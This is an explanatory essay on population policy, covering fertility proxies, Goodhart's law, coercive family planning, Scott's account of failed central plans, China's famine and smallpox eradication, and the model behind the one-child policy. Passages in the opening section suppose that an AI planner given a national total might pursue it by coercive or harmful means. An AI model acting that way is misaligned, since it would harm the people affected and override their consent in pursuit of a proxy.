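# AI that optimizes health, births and welfare across whole populations, and what the history of central planning shows

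## What does it mean to optimize a population?

In *Population Policy*, Demeny (2003) defines the term as the institutional arrangements and programmes through which governments deliberately influence demographic change. In the twentieth century, ministries, foundations and international agencies tried to reduce deaths and to raise or lower births across whole countries, using methods that ranged from clinics and vaccines to quotas and police. AI systems now do a small part of this work, mostly by ranking people for services. A more capable system could take an instruction such as "raise life expectancy" or "raise the birth rate" and search for ways to carry it out. The earlier attempts are therefore relevant to what such a system might do.

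### Totals, proxies and targets

An aggregate objective is a single number for a whole population, such as total births or average life expectancy, that someone tries to raise or lower. The planner is whoever chooses policies to change that number, whether a ministry, a committee or an AI system.

The most common aggregate objective in this history is the total fertility rate, the number of children the average woman would have if current birth rates at each age lasted through her life. Statisticians compute it from one year's records by adding up the births per woman in each of the seven five-year age groups from 15 to 49, then multiplying by five, because a woman spends five years in each group. If the seven rates sum to 0.28 births per woman per year, the total fertility rate is 1.4. Without migration, a population holds steady over the generations at a rate of about 2.1, called the replacement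 level. It is above 2 because some girls die before they can become mothers and women bear slightly more boys than girls.

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through every childbearing age under a single year's birth rates. When women postpone births, the rate falls even if each of them ends up with as many children as her mother had. Since 1995 the average age at childbearing has risen by about three years in the richer regions and in many poorer countries, including China and India, according to IPS's *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). When that age rises by a tenth of a year annually, the total fertility rate is roughly a tenth lower than it would otherwise be, so a country whose women will eventually have two children each would report about 1.8.

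The total fertility rate is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. A government may want enough workers to pay for pensions, or it may want couples to be able to have the families they hope for. In countries with very low fertility, couples typically hope for about two children, according to UNFPA, the United Nations population agency.

A target is a value of a proxy that officials or systems are held accountable for reaching. Targets are often several steps removed from their purpose. The governments that tried to lower birth rates after the Second World War mostly hoped to reduce poverty by doing so. But a field worker could not control the birth rate, so programmes counted what workers did instead. *Controlling Passions*, by the historian Matthew Connelly, reports that by 1977 seven countries, including Egypt, India and South Korea, paid family planning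 staff by the number of intrauterine devices (IUDs) they inserted. Administrators preferred IUDs and sterilization because they could not be sure that people used the pills and condoms they took home.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it stood for once people or systems are rewarded for changing it. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they will soon start hanging up on difficult customers. The same problem affected the count of IUD insertions in the Indian state of Maharashtra. A government study there in 1971 found that almost 58 percent of the women had pain after the insertion, 43 percent had severe bleeding, and most field workers had no training in family planning. Each insertion counted in full despite these problems. Women began to refuse the device, and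 by Connelly's account it took nearly twenty years to regain its popularity.

To judge how well people's lives are going, which a birth rate does not show, economists use a social welfare function. This is a rule that combines the well-being of many people into one score so that a planner can rank policies. Suppose one policy leaves two people with well-being of 10 and 2, and another leaves them with 6 and 5. The first policy ranks higher if the rule is to add up well-being, 12 to 11, but the second ranks higher if only the worse-off person counts, 5 to 2.

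The choice of rule matters even more when a policy changes how many people there are. If a third person with a well-being of 3 joins the pair at 6 and 5, the sum rises from 11 to 14 but the average falls from 5.5 to about 4.7. A planner maximizing the sum would welcome that birth, while one maximizing the average would try to prevent it, even though it makes neither of the other two people worse off.

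Averages of this kind influenced aid policy in the 1960s. Preventing a birth raises income per head at once, even if nobody earns more, because the same total is divided among fewer people. Stephen Enke, an economist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that paying poor people to accept sterilization or an IUD would promote economic development 250 times as effectively as other kinds of aid. One of Enke's studies reached President Lyndon Johnson in 1965, and Connelly writes that it convinced him to withhold food aid from India despite the threat of famine.

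### Allocating, advising and acting

An AI system can enter this kind of work in three roles, which differ in how much of the planner's job people hand over.

An allocation tool ranks people for a service when there isn't enough of it for everyone who could use it. For example, a health insurer may employ enough nurses to follow two thousand patients at home, and use software to score every patient so that the nurses know whom to call first. Officials or managers have already decided what the service is, how much of it to buy and what it is for. Hospitals, insurers and welfare offices have used such tools for years, and some Japanese prefectures use AI to suggest marriage partners to single residents.

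An adviser works on the policy itself. It may forecast how a tax credit would affect births, or compare two ways to spend a health budget, and people then decide. At least one government also has an AI in this role at the top level. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, to support its decisions and analyse them in real time (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). The system now also advises the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*. Ministers still make the decisions, at least formally. How much that protects anyone depends on whether ministers have the time and knowledge to disagree with the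 system.

In the third role, an AI system holds a broad goal and acts on it. Someone would tell it to raise life expectancy, give it access to budgets, public messaging or enforcement, and let it choose the means without approving each step. The Emirates have also moved some way in this direction. The cabinet has approved a list of federal services to hand to agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*), and the government aims to use such systems in half of its sectors and operations within two years (Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*). But an agent that processes licence applications isn't pursuing an aggregate objective, and the cabinet's adviser, though close to national objectives, has no power to act on them. No system yet appears to have both a national total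 to raise and the freedom to choose how to raise it.

### From eugenics to the baby bust

The first modern laws on who should have children came out of eugenics, a movement that began in nineteenth-century Britain. It aimed to breed better people by encouraging "fit" parents and sterilizing the "unfit". Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927, and Nazi Germany sterilized roughly 400,000 people under a 1933 law. Eugenicists cared at least as much about which people had children as about how many. In the 1930s some of them allied with feminists who promoted birth control to free women, and the alliance took the name "family planning". Connelly remarks that the name did not specify who would do the planning.

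After 1945 the worry shifted to population size. Better nutrition and health care lowered death rates in poor countries while birth rates stayed high, so populations grew faster than ever before. Cold War strategists feared that hungry countries would turn communist. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1969 the US Congress raised the family planning budget of its aid agency, USAID, to $50 million, twenty times what it had been three years earlier. Agency officials complained that they could not spend that much, but Congress doubled the budget two years later. By 1970, 27 countries had announced that they meant to cut their birth rates, though only five had substantial programmes.

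The most coercive phase followed. India ran a mass sterilization campaign in 1975–77, and China began its one-child policy around 1980. Opposition grew among religious conservatives and among feminists inside family planning organizations. In 1994, a United Nations conference in Cairo rejected population targets and the rewards and penalties governments had used to meet them.

Since then, the fear has shifted from too many births to too few. The world's total fertility rate fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.3 in 2023, and more than half of all countries are now below replacement, IPS reports. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that humanity as a whole probably fell below replacement this year. They expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the United Nations' central projection has it growing to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s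 (Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). They also find that none of the usual explanations, such as housing costs or women's education, accounts for the pattern across countries. If they are right, a planner who wants to raise births does not know what to change.

Governments are trying to optimize their populations anyway. The number that wanted to raise their birth rates rose from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015, according to UNFPA. Singapore has reversed its policy. In the 1970s it excluded families with more than three children from public housing. In 2025 its total fertility rate was 0.87, and for the 2026 financial year the government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives, according to Aris. Mann (2026), in *Singapore is scrambling to stabilize birthrates*, describes a national government initiative focused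 entirely on the birth rate. DuBoff, in *The Population Panic, Then and Now*, compares Ehrlich with Elon Musk, who believes that low birth rates will end civilization, and finds that both take the same narrow view of whose lives matter.

### Connelly's thesis and its critics

The standard critical history of the movement to reduce births is Connelly's book *Fatal Misconception* (2008). Its title refers to the belief that one could "know other people's interests better than they knew it themselves" (quoted in Times Higher Education's 2008 review, also titled *Fatal Misconception*). Connelly argues that because the people in charge acted for humanity as a whole, they were not accountable to any particular group. Donors, consultants and ministers set the goals, and the villagers who were supposed to benefit could not correct them. He adds that the programmes achieved rather little of their purpose.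 Fertility also fell dramatically in Brazil, Algeria and Turkey, which made minimal efforts at family planning.

Not all demographers accepted this. McQuillan (2010), reviewing Connelly's *Fatal Misconception*, grants that the fixation on numbers of "acceptors" in countries like India was shameful and that demographers were often complicit, but argues that Connelly judges with hindsight. Through the 1950s and 1960s each new set of population projections soon proved too low, so policymakers had good reason to worry. McQuillan adds that Connelly overlooks research showing that many couples in nineteenth-century Europe already wanted fewer children before they had good means of limiting births. This point has some force, because if people in poor countries also wanted fewer children but lacked the means, a programme that offered contraception served their interests as they saw them.

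Judging how much the programmes achieved requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without them. Connelly's essay credits them with at most about a quarter of the worldwide fall in fertility since the 1950s. His book repeats a much lower figure, under five percent. *A New Lens on a Familiar Question* (Seligman 2008) traces that figure to a 1994 study by the economist Lant Pritchett, which attributed five to ten percent of the differences in fertility between countries to family planning programmes or lack of access to contraceptives. The study did not measure a share of the decline over time, so the two figures measure different things.

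Better evidence comes from Matlab, a district of Bangladesh where health workers brought women the contraceptive of their choice at home, while a neighbouring area had only the ordinary government service. Fertility in the comparison area also fell, from more than six children per woman to fewer than four, so looking only at the programme area would credit the project with a decline that was largely happening anyway. But the economists Shareen Joshi and T. Paul Schultz found that fertility was 15 percent lower in the programme area, where women were also healthier and households had more assets. Seligman takes this as proof that Connelly left out the good that family planning did. The finding doesn't answer Connelly's complaint about quotas, however, because the project achieved these gains by making contraception easy to get for women who wanted it.

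### The total or the times?

This leaves open which failures came from pursuing a total and which came from the politics of the time, and the answer matters for AI. An AI planner in a decent democracy might avoid most of the harm if it came mainly from racism, Cold War panic and governments that people could not vote out. But if the harm came from pursuing a single number, even a planner with no prejudices could repeat it.

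In *Swimming?*, a reply to Connelly at a demographers' conference, Pritchett (2008) suggests three possible explanations for why people did things that now look horrifying. They may have been following assumptions that nearly everyone around them shared, they may have been a committed few with beliefs that seemed odd even then, or they may have picked the best option open to them in a hard situation. Pritchett puts eugenics and the population scare in the first group, since both were conventional wisdom in their day and later became disreputable.

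Some of the record is harder to explain by the politics of its time. In 1969 Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, said the bank would not finance health care unless it was strictly related to population control, because health facilities usually reduced the death rate and so increased population growth. The deduction is correct. A clinic that keeps children alive adds people, so a planner whose only aim is slower population growth has to count that as a loss, whatever the planner's politics.

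Other harms depended on a particular kind of government. Indian officials made sterilization a condition of new housing for people from demolished slums only after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had suspended the constitution and jailed more than 100,000 opponents. Voters voted her party out at the next election.

Cash payments are harder to classify as coercive or voluntary. Coercion means getting compliance through force, threats or withholding things people need, and philosophers and policymakers disagree about whether a large payment to a desperate person counts. International consultants advised governments to offer up to a month's wages to people who agreed to sterilization. In India, Connelly reports, the number who accepted rose and fell with the size of the payment and shot up when famine threatened. This was already happening in the early 1970s, when India still had a free press and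 an elected government.

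## Why did some grand plans for human welfare fail while others succeeded?

Population control was one of many attempts by twentieth-century governments to reorganize the lives of millions of people for their own good. Some of these plans impoverished or killed the people they were supposed to help, while others, such as the eradication of smallpox, did enormous good. The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), gave the best-known explanation of the failures.

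### Legibility and local knowledge

Scott starts with how little early states knew about the people they ruled. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban proposed an annual census to Louis XIV, so that the king could learn how many subjects he had and how rich or poor each region was. Over the following centuries, officials gave people permanent surnames, standardized weights and measures, and mapped who owned each field. Scott calls the result legibility, meaning how far a state can see and count the people and things it governs. He does not think legibility is bad in itself, since a register that helps a tax collector find a household also helps a doctor find it during an epidemic.

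To make a society legible, officials record the features they need and leave out the rest. People then adapt to what officials record. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count without going inside. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and the damage to their health lasted more than a century, according to a passage from Scott quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*.

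Much of what officials leave out is practical knowledge. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for what people can learn only from experience, such as a farmer's sense of when a particular field will be dry enough to sow. Workplaces depend on it too. In a work-to-rule strike, employees do only what the rulebook requires, and production nearly stops because the rulebook omits the improvisations that keep the place running. A plan for a village or a farm has similar gaps. If it also forces people to give up their old habits, it destroys the know-how that might have made it work.

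Governments often simplify without causing catastrophes. Scott argues that the worst cases of social engineering combined four necessary conditions. The state had made society legible enough to reorganize. Its leaders believed in high modernism, Scott's name for the confidence that society can be redesigned from above on scientific lines. The government was authoritarian and willing to use force. The population could not resist, often because war, revolution or colonial rule had broken its organizations. In parliamentary countries, high modernists had to bargain with organized citizens, and Scott thinks their ambitions could then lead to useful reform.

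### A forest and a resettlement

Scott's introductory example is German forestry. Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and looked for a way to calculate how much timber a forest would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, and Beckmann counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians then calculated the volume of wood in a standard tree of each size and produced tables that a forester could use to estimate the yield of a whole forest from an office.

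Foresters then changed the forests to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted a single species in straight rows, all at the same time. They favoured Norway spruce because it grew fast and sold well. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicinal plants the old mixed forest had provided, but the first crop of timber was so good that foresters around the world copied the method.

The timber suffered only after foresters planted a second crop, about a century later, because a crop can take eighty years to mature. The first spruces had lived off soil that the old forest had built up. Dead wood, undergrowth and the animals living in them had kept renewing that soil, but the foresters had removed them. Timber production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

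The case of the spruce forests is weaker evidence against planning than its fame suggests. The new forests reversed a decline in the wood supply, and the later losses were declines from an exceptionally large first crop. An official in 1800 who cared about timber for the next two generations would have been right to plant spruce. But it does show that a total can rise for decades while the conditions that sustain it get worse, and that nobody watching only the total would notice.

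Tanzania is a harder case because its government was trying to improve people's lives. Julius Nyerere, the country's first president, wanted to give rural families schools, clinics, clean water and tractors, but could not see how to do so while 11 million of the 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. In the 1960s he promoted *ujamaa* villages, which were voluntary socialist cooperatives. Few families joined, and in December 1973 he made living in villages compulsory.

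By 1976 the campaign had moved at least 5 million people, by most accounts the largest forced resettlement in independent Africa up to that time. Officials announced that only people who moved peacefully would get famine relief, and they burned many houses so that the owners could not return. They preferred to put the new villages along main roads, where they could easily reach and supervise them. About 60 percent of the villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming. Many farmers now lived too far from their fields to guard the crops against pests, and crowding often helped cholera and livestock diseases spread.

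Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Nyerere calculated that the 1.2 billion shillings it spent would have bought a cow for every family in the country. Scott blames the disruption of the move, but drought also cut harvests in those years, and the compulsory phase began only at the end of 1973. The campaign therefore probably explains only some of the imports.

Nyerere reported 2 million people living in villages in 1973, about 9.1 million in June 1975, and later 13 million in 7,684 villages. Regional officials competed to report high numbers, and they counted a few truckloads of angry families left beside surveyors' stakes as a village. In a few regions, officials declared existing settlements to be planned villages, which raised the total without moving anyone. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The number of people in villages was a proxy for better schools,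 health and harvests, and officials found ways to raise it without improving any of them.

Tanzania already had some villages of the kind Nyerere had first described. In the remote Songea district, young activists started communal villages in 1960 on their own initiative, and fifteen of these villages eventually formed an association. One had a school and a milling cooperative that its neighbours envied. When the government ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco, a laborious crop that earned them nothing, the villagers protested. The ruling party banned their association in 1968 and seized its property.

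Slate Star Codex takes such episodes as evidence that these schemes succeeded at their real purpose, which was to make people easier to tax and control. That would explain the roadside sites and the treatment of the Songea villages, but it fits the rest of the campaign less well. Nyerere spent years trying to persuade people before he forced them, and a government that mainly wanted revenue had little reason to disrupt the farms it hoped to tax. Scott himself classes the campaign as mainly a development and welfare project, which makes it more relevant to well-intentioned planners.

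### Two measurements of China's famine

Scott bases these stories on documents and eyewitness reports, so he cannot measure how much of the damage each policy caused. Economists have come closer for China's famine of 1959–61, because they can compare records from different provinces and counties. The famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialize the country and collectivize its farms within a few years.

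In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) estimate that the countryside as a whole had enough food to keep people alive in 1959, even after harvests fell and the state took a large share to feed the cities, export and store. The countryside kept about 2,330 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 they estimate people needed to survive. The average would have fallen below that level only if the state had taken 73 percent of the harvest, several times the share in the official records. Since people starved anyway, some places must have had far less food than others.

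They also found that the death rate was higher in provinces that had grown more food per person, a relationship that did not normally exist. They suggest this happened because officials set each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from fertile regions.

A simplified example shows how this could starve the regions that grow the most food. Suppose people need 200 kilograms of grain a year to do farm work and 86 to stay alive, about the ratio Meng and colleagues use. A fertile region normally grows 400 kilograms per person and a poor one 250, so the state sets quotas of 200 and 50, leaving 200 in each. Then both harvests fall by 30 percent, to 280 and 175, but the quotas stay the same. That leaves 80 kilograms per person in the fertile region, where people starve, and 125 in the poor one, where they survive. If the regions have equal populations,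 they still average over 100 kilograms per person, enough to keep everyone alive.

Meng and colleagues tested this with data from 19 provinces with 77 percent of China's population. Because officials at the time had exaggerated harvests, the economists estimated them from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They found a similar pattern across 511 counties, where they judged the famine's severity by how many people from each birth year were still alive in 1990. Deaths also rose with the gap between the harvest officials would have expected from past years and the harvest the economists estimated.

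By one rough calculation, the quota system explains 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths. Most of the deaths had other causes, such as the zeal of provincial leaders. The finding matters because the quota rule looks reasonable. Taking more from regions that can spare more is fair, and it would have worked if officials had adjusted the quotas after the harvest. But communications were weak, and reporting bad news was politically dangerous. Officials collected the grain around November 1959, deaths peaked early in 1960, and the government began a systematic response only that summer. Peasants could not protect themselves because the state had banned them from storing grain privately and stopped them from moving away.

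One reason the harvests fell was a campaign against sparrows. In 1958 the government set out to eliminate rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. It included sparrows because they eat grain, which seemed reasonable, as VoxDev, a site that summarizes development research, points out. But sparrows feed their young largely on insects, including some that destroy crops. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to reimport the birds. Mao went ahead. Crowds smashed nests and banged pots to keep the birds flying until they dropped from exhaustion, and killed about two billion in two years.

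Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated how killing sparrows affected harvests and deaths. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so the researchers used modern sightings to score how well each county's climate and soil suited the birds. They took crop figures from county histories that local committees compiled from archives decades later, when there was less pressure to lie. The sample covers 610 rural counties from 1954 to 1965. If killing sparrows damaged crops, harvests in counties that suited sparrows well should have worsened relative to those in other counties after 1957. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

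Before the campaign, harvests in sparrow-friendly counties were not falling behind those elsewhere. From 1958 to 1961, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3 percent of its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which are less exposed to many pests because they grow underground, did not suffer the same losses, and their production later rose in those counties. The state also took a larger share of the harvest from sparrow-friendly counties until 1961, probably because officials expected the campaign to increase yields. In 1960, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, when the average death rate was 33.9 per 1,000.

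Frank and colleagues add up these effects and attribute 1.95 million deaths and about a fifth of the crop losses during the famine to the campaign. The evidence is stronger for the crop losses than for the deaths. When the researchers combined the four years from 1958 to 1961, their main measure of suitability no longer showed a clear effect on mortality, though a simpler comparison of counties above and below the median did. They also had no records of insect numbers, so they inferred the insects' role from the pattern of crops and from reports at the time.

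The two studies describe overlapping causes, so their shares of the death toll cannot be added together. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of sparrows would have killed so many people if the state had not also taken too much grain. The central decision to kill sparrows reduced the harvest, and a central rule for collecting grain prevented the system from responding to the reduction.

### Smallpox and Matlab

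The campaign against smallpox was also centrally planned, and on a larger scale. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched an intensified programme in 1967 to eliminate the disease everywhere. The programme relied at first on mass vaccination, so its staff had to reach almost everyone, including the people hardest to find.

A shortage of resources can reveal that a plan asks for too much. The American doctor William Foege faced an outbreak in a remote area of eastern Nigeria. His team worked out where infected people might travel while they still felt healthy and vaccinated people in those places. They stopped the outbreak within two weeks after vaccinating only 7 to 8 percent of the population, according to the Lasker Foundation's *William Foege*.

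In 1968 the smallpox eradication programme began to shift from vaccinating everyone to what it called surveillance and containment. Workers searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. This worked because smallpox usually spread through prolonged face-to-face contact, so a patient infected few people and health workers could generally find them in time. West Africa got rid of smallpox a year and a half earlier than planned, and at lower cost.

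India took longer to eradicate smallpox. Its national programme began in 1962, and the disease was still spreading there a decade later. *India and the Himalayan Area*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, calls the first half of 1974 the programme's darkest months. By then, special epidemiologists sent by the government and the WHO were checking diagnoses, tracing the source of each outbreak and supervising its containment. India had its last case in May 1975, and the last naturally spreading case in the world occurred in Somalia in 1977. The global campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. The Center for Global Development estimates that every 26 days the United States recovers everything it contributed, because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

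The eradication of smallpox sometimes involved force. In the final stages in South Asia, from 1973 to 1975, American doctors working for the WHO intimidated local health officials and sometimes had people vaccinated against their will. The Nepali Times reports that coerced vaccination was not common, but cites the historian Paul Greenough's finding that teams in India and Bangladesh sometimes used heavy-handed methods. In one case in Bihar in 1975, health officials took police with them to a tribal person's home. Coercion in India's family planning campaign had also made people afraid of government health workers, and California Healthline describes the hesitancy and resistance that smallpox workers met as a result.

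The family planning trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, used no force. In 1975, an earlier project there sent workers door to door with contraceptive pills. Many women accepted them, but many soon stopped, partly because of side effects that the workers weren't trained to treat. In 1977 the researchers replaced this project with a better service in about half of the district's 141 villages. Trained local women visited married women roughly every two weeks, offered a choice of methods, and helped with side effects. Within two years, contraceptive use among married women in those villages rose from under a tenth to about a third.

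Joshi and Schultz estimated that fertility was 15 percent lower in the programme villages, using censuses from before and after the programme began and a 1996 household survey. That is nearly one child fewer for a woman who would otherwise have had six. The difference had appeared by 1982 and was still there in 1996. Child mortality also fell further in these villages.

The trial has two weaknesses. The researchers chose a continuous block of villages for the programme instead of selecting villages at random, so the block might have differed from its surroundings in ways that earlier data did not reveal. The programme also added vaccinations and other care for mothers and children over the years, so contraception cannot account for all of the improvement in health. Even so, the trial had a comparison group from the start, which almost no other large population programme of the period had.

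### What separated the successes from the failures?

The smallpox and sparrow campaigns had equally clear goals, and the sparrow campaign came close to achieving its goal. They differed in how their goals were linked to people's welfare. Every case of smallpox was itself a harm, and nobody depended on the virus for anything. Killing sparrows was only a proxy for increasing the grain supply, and it turned out to be a bad one.

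Central plans also tend to work better when they depend less on local conditions. Scott accepts that central control can be the best way to handle epidemics, pollution and floods, and to manufacture aircraft. He also writes that Soviet collective farms did well with wheat, which is sturdy and needs little care between sowing and harvest, but badly with fruit and vegetables, which need attention from someone who knows the plot. A vaccine, like wheat, needs little local knowledge because it works in much the same way wherever it is given, while a good site for a village depends on the soil, the water, the distance to the fields and what the residents know how to grow.

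But the smallpox programme also needed local knowledge. Foege had to know where people travelled, and field officers in India hired workers from the communities they searched and adapted their plans as they learned. Mass vaccination, the earlier strategy, had needed little local knowledge and had done worse where the disease was hardest to stop. The change of strategy is therefore consistent with Scott's theory, and the programme's success was not due to central planning alone.

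Fast feedback helped too. A smallpox team could see within weeks whether it had stopped an outbreak, whereas a German forester might not live to see the second crop of spruce planted. But quick results are useful only if someone reports them and those in charge are willing to change course. China's leaders could have learned about the failed harvest of 1959 within weeks, but local officials had strong reasons not to tell them. In 1960, after insects had stripped the leaves from city trees, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin still claimed that the sparrow campaign had helped crops. The blog Scattered Thoughts, summarizing Scott, attributes the danger to an ideology that hides failure and a power that can overrule resistance, both of which were present in the famine.

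The smallpox programme dealt with the same problem by employing people to find cases that local officials had missed or not reported. The programme used each new case to decide where to go next. For Tanzania's regional officials, by contrast, honestly reporting an empty village would have meant admitting their own failure.

Reversibility explains less than one might expect. Eradicating a disease is about as irreversible as a policy can be, and is meant to be. The sparrow campaign was partly reversible: Mao dropped the birds from the list of pests in March 1960, and China reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union. Rice and wheat harvests in the affected counties had recovered by about 1965, too late for the people who had already died. Testing a plan on a small scale before applying it to everyone protected people better. Foege's approach began with one outbreak, and Matlab's with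 half a district. China killed its sparrows everywhere at once, so it had no untouched region where people could see crops doing better.

But a pilot is useful only if its conditions resemble those of the full program. Tanzania ran many pilot settlements in the 1960s, and officials kept some of them going as showpieces. One with only three hundred settlers had nine tractors, four bulldozers and about fifteen administrators and specialists, so the government could learn nothing from it about how thousands of ordinary villages would fare.

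Consent is the hardest of these explanations to assess. People consented in Matlab but not under villagization, yet smallpox eradication succeeded with some coercion, so a programme can reach its goal without everyone's agreement. Epidemics are arguably different, because someone who refuses vaccination during an outbreak may infect the neighbours, while a farmer who refuses to leave a good field endangers nobody else. This argument supports compulsion only when the danger to others is real and vaccination would reduce it, and even then compulsion can make people less willing to accept the next vaccine.

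Planners also learn things from refusal that they would otherwise miss. When women in Matlab stopped taking the pill, the researchers saw that the first project was not good enough and improved it. Tanzanian farmers who would not move often had sound reasons, such as fertile soil or a nearby source of water. Once officials forced them to go, those reasons no longer affected the plan. Consent therefore has practical as well as moral value, because when people can decline a service, planners have to make it worth accepting.

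### Did Scott choose only failures?

One objection to Scott is that he chose his cases because they failed. A doctor who studied only patients who died after an operation would find that all of them had had surgery, but that would not show that surgery usually kills. To show that his four conditions usually lead to failure, Scott would need to know how many ambitious plans met them and turned out well.

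Part of the reply is that his claim is narrower. He says the four conditions are necessary for a full-scale disaster, so disasters are the right cases to test it against. A single catastrophe of social engineering in a free country whose organized citizens could resist would count against him, but a success under the same four conditions would not, because he does not say that they always lead to disaster. But "full-scale" is vague enough that a defender of the theory could dismiss an awkward case as too small, and India's family planning abuses before the suspension of democracy show that serious harm does not require all four conditions.

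The studies of China's famine avoid some of the problem by comparing counties and provinces that suffered to different degrees under the same government. They can show that a particular quota rule or campaign made the famine worse, but not how often central plans fail. Calculating that rate would require a complete list of such plans, which no one has.

The explanation also depends on which lesson one draws from Scott's cases. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, places Scott's book at the end of a long campaign against central planning by economists of the Austrian school. Friedrich Hayek, the best known of them, argued that no central office could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Capable AI systems may provide a new test of that claim. If scattered knowledge were the whole explanation for failed plans, the success of smallpox eradication would be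 surprising. Scott rejects the Austrian reading of his book. He thinks that large corporations and markets also impose crude simplifications, and he objects to planners who exclude local knowledge, not to planning as such.

China is the most useful counterexample to a sweeping version of his theory. The government that caused the famine had the same leaders and much the same powers several years earlier, when it was already authoritarian, ambitious and largely free of organized opposition. Yet the national death rate fell steadily from 1954 to 1957. The government's earlier public health measures saved lives and even helped limit the famine's toll. Because of widespread use of the insecticide DDT and other disease control, infectious diseases killed far fewer people than in most famines.

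## How did an engineer's model help produce China's one-child policy, and did the policy work?

By the end of the 1970s China had close to a billion people. Deng Xiaoping, who emerged as leader after Mao's death in 1976, wanted to raise income per head quickly, and slower population growth would help. In 1980 his government called on most couples to have only one child. Part of the justification came from Song Jian, a missile scientist who had started working on population two years earlier.

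### From missiles to birth rates

Song had studied in Moscow in the 1950s and specialized in control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a goal. An engineer who knows how a missile responds to its controls can calculate which settings will bring it to its target. In the 1970s a few European mathematicians applied the same method to populations, with the birth rate as the control. Their inspiration was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, a foundation concerned with the world's future. The report used a computer model to argue that the world economy was heading for catastrophe through pollution or a lack of resources or food.

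The Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder and his group imagined an island that nobody could enter or leave, whose population did not have the desired mix of ages, perhaps because too many people were old. They asked which birth rate would bring the population to the desired mix as quickly as possible, according to Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy*.

In the best-known account, which the science writer Matt Ridley takes from the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, Song and Olsder talked over a beer at a congress in Helsinki in 1978. But in Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, Olsder says that he had already described the work to Song in 1975, in a bar at his university in Twente, and that they met again in Helsinki. Either way, Song began his own population research in 1978.

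Back in China, he formed a small team with his colleague Yu Jingyuan and the computer expert Li Guangyuan. They had a large advantage over the country's demographers, because hardly anyone outside the military could use a computer.

### How the model worked

The team worked out for themselves an equation that researchers elsewhere already knew as the McKendrick equation, after A. G. McKendrick, who studied epidemics in the 1920s. Bacaër (2011), in *A Short History of Mathematical Population Dynamics*, gives Song's version in two lines:

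∂P/∂t + ∂P/∂x = −m(x) P(x, t)

P(0, t) = b(t) · f · ∫ h(x) P(x, t) dx

P(x, t) is the number of people aged x at time t, and m(x) is the death rate at age x. On the left of the first line, ∂P/∂t is how fast the number of people of a given age changes over time, and ∂P/∂x is how the number changes from one age to the next at a single moment. People get a year older every year, so the sum of the two terms is how fast the number of people born at the same time changes as they age. The line means that this number falls only through deaths, because the model leaves out migration.

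The second line is the birth condition, which gives the number of newborns, P(0, t). The fraction of newborns who are girls is f, about 0.487, and multiplying the population by f gives a rough count of women. The function h(x) describes how births are spread over mothers' ages, and its values add up to 1. The integral sign, ∫, means adding up over all ages. Finally, b(t) is the total fertility rate at time t, the control that Song wanted to set.

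Of 1,000 newborns, about 490 are girls, and at 1978 death rates about 460 of them would live to have children. They must have about 2.2 babies each to produce another 1,000, which is why Song's team put the replacement level at 2.19. If they have one each (b = 1), every generation is slightly less than half the size of the one before, so the original 1,000 are followed by about 460 people, then about 210, then fewer than 100.

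The total population falls much more slowly, because the large older generations are still alive. To project this total, the team divided the population by single years of age. For each year up to 2080, their program made everyone a year older, removed the people who would have died and added the newborns. They started with a population of about 980 million in 1980 and ran the program with several fertility rates, each held constant for the whole century.

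| Children per woman | Projected population |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.26 billion in 2080 |
| 2.3 | 2.12 billion in 2080 |
| 2.0 | Peak of 1.53 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | Peak of 1.17 billion around 2030 |
| 1.0 | Peak of 1.05 billion around 2000 |

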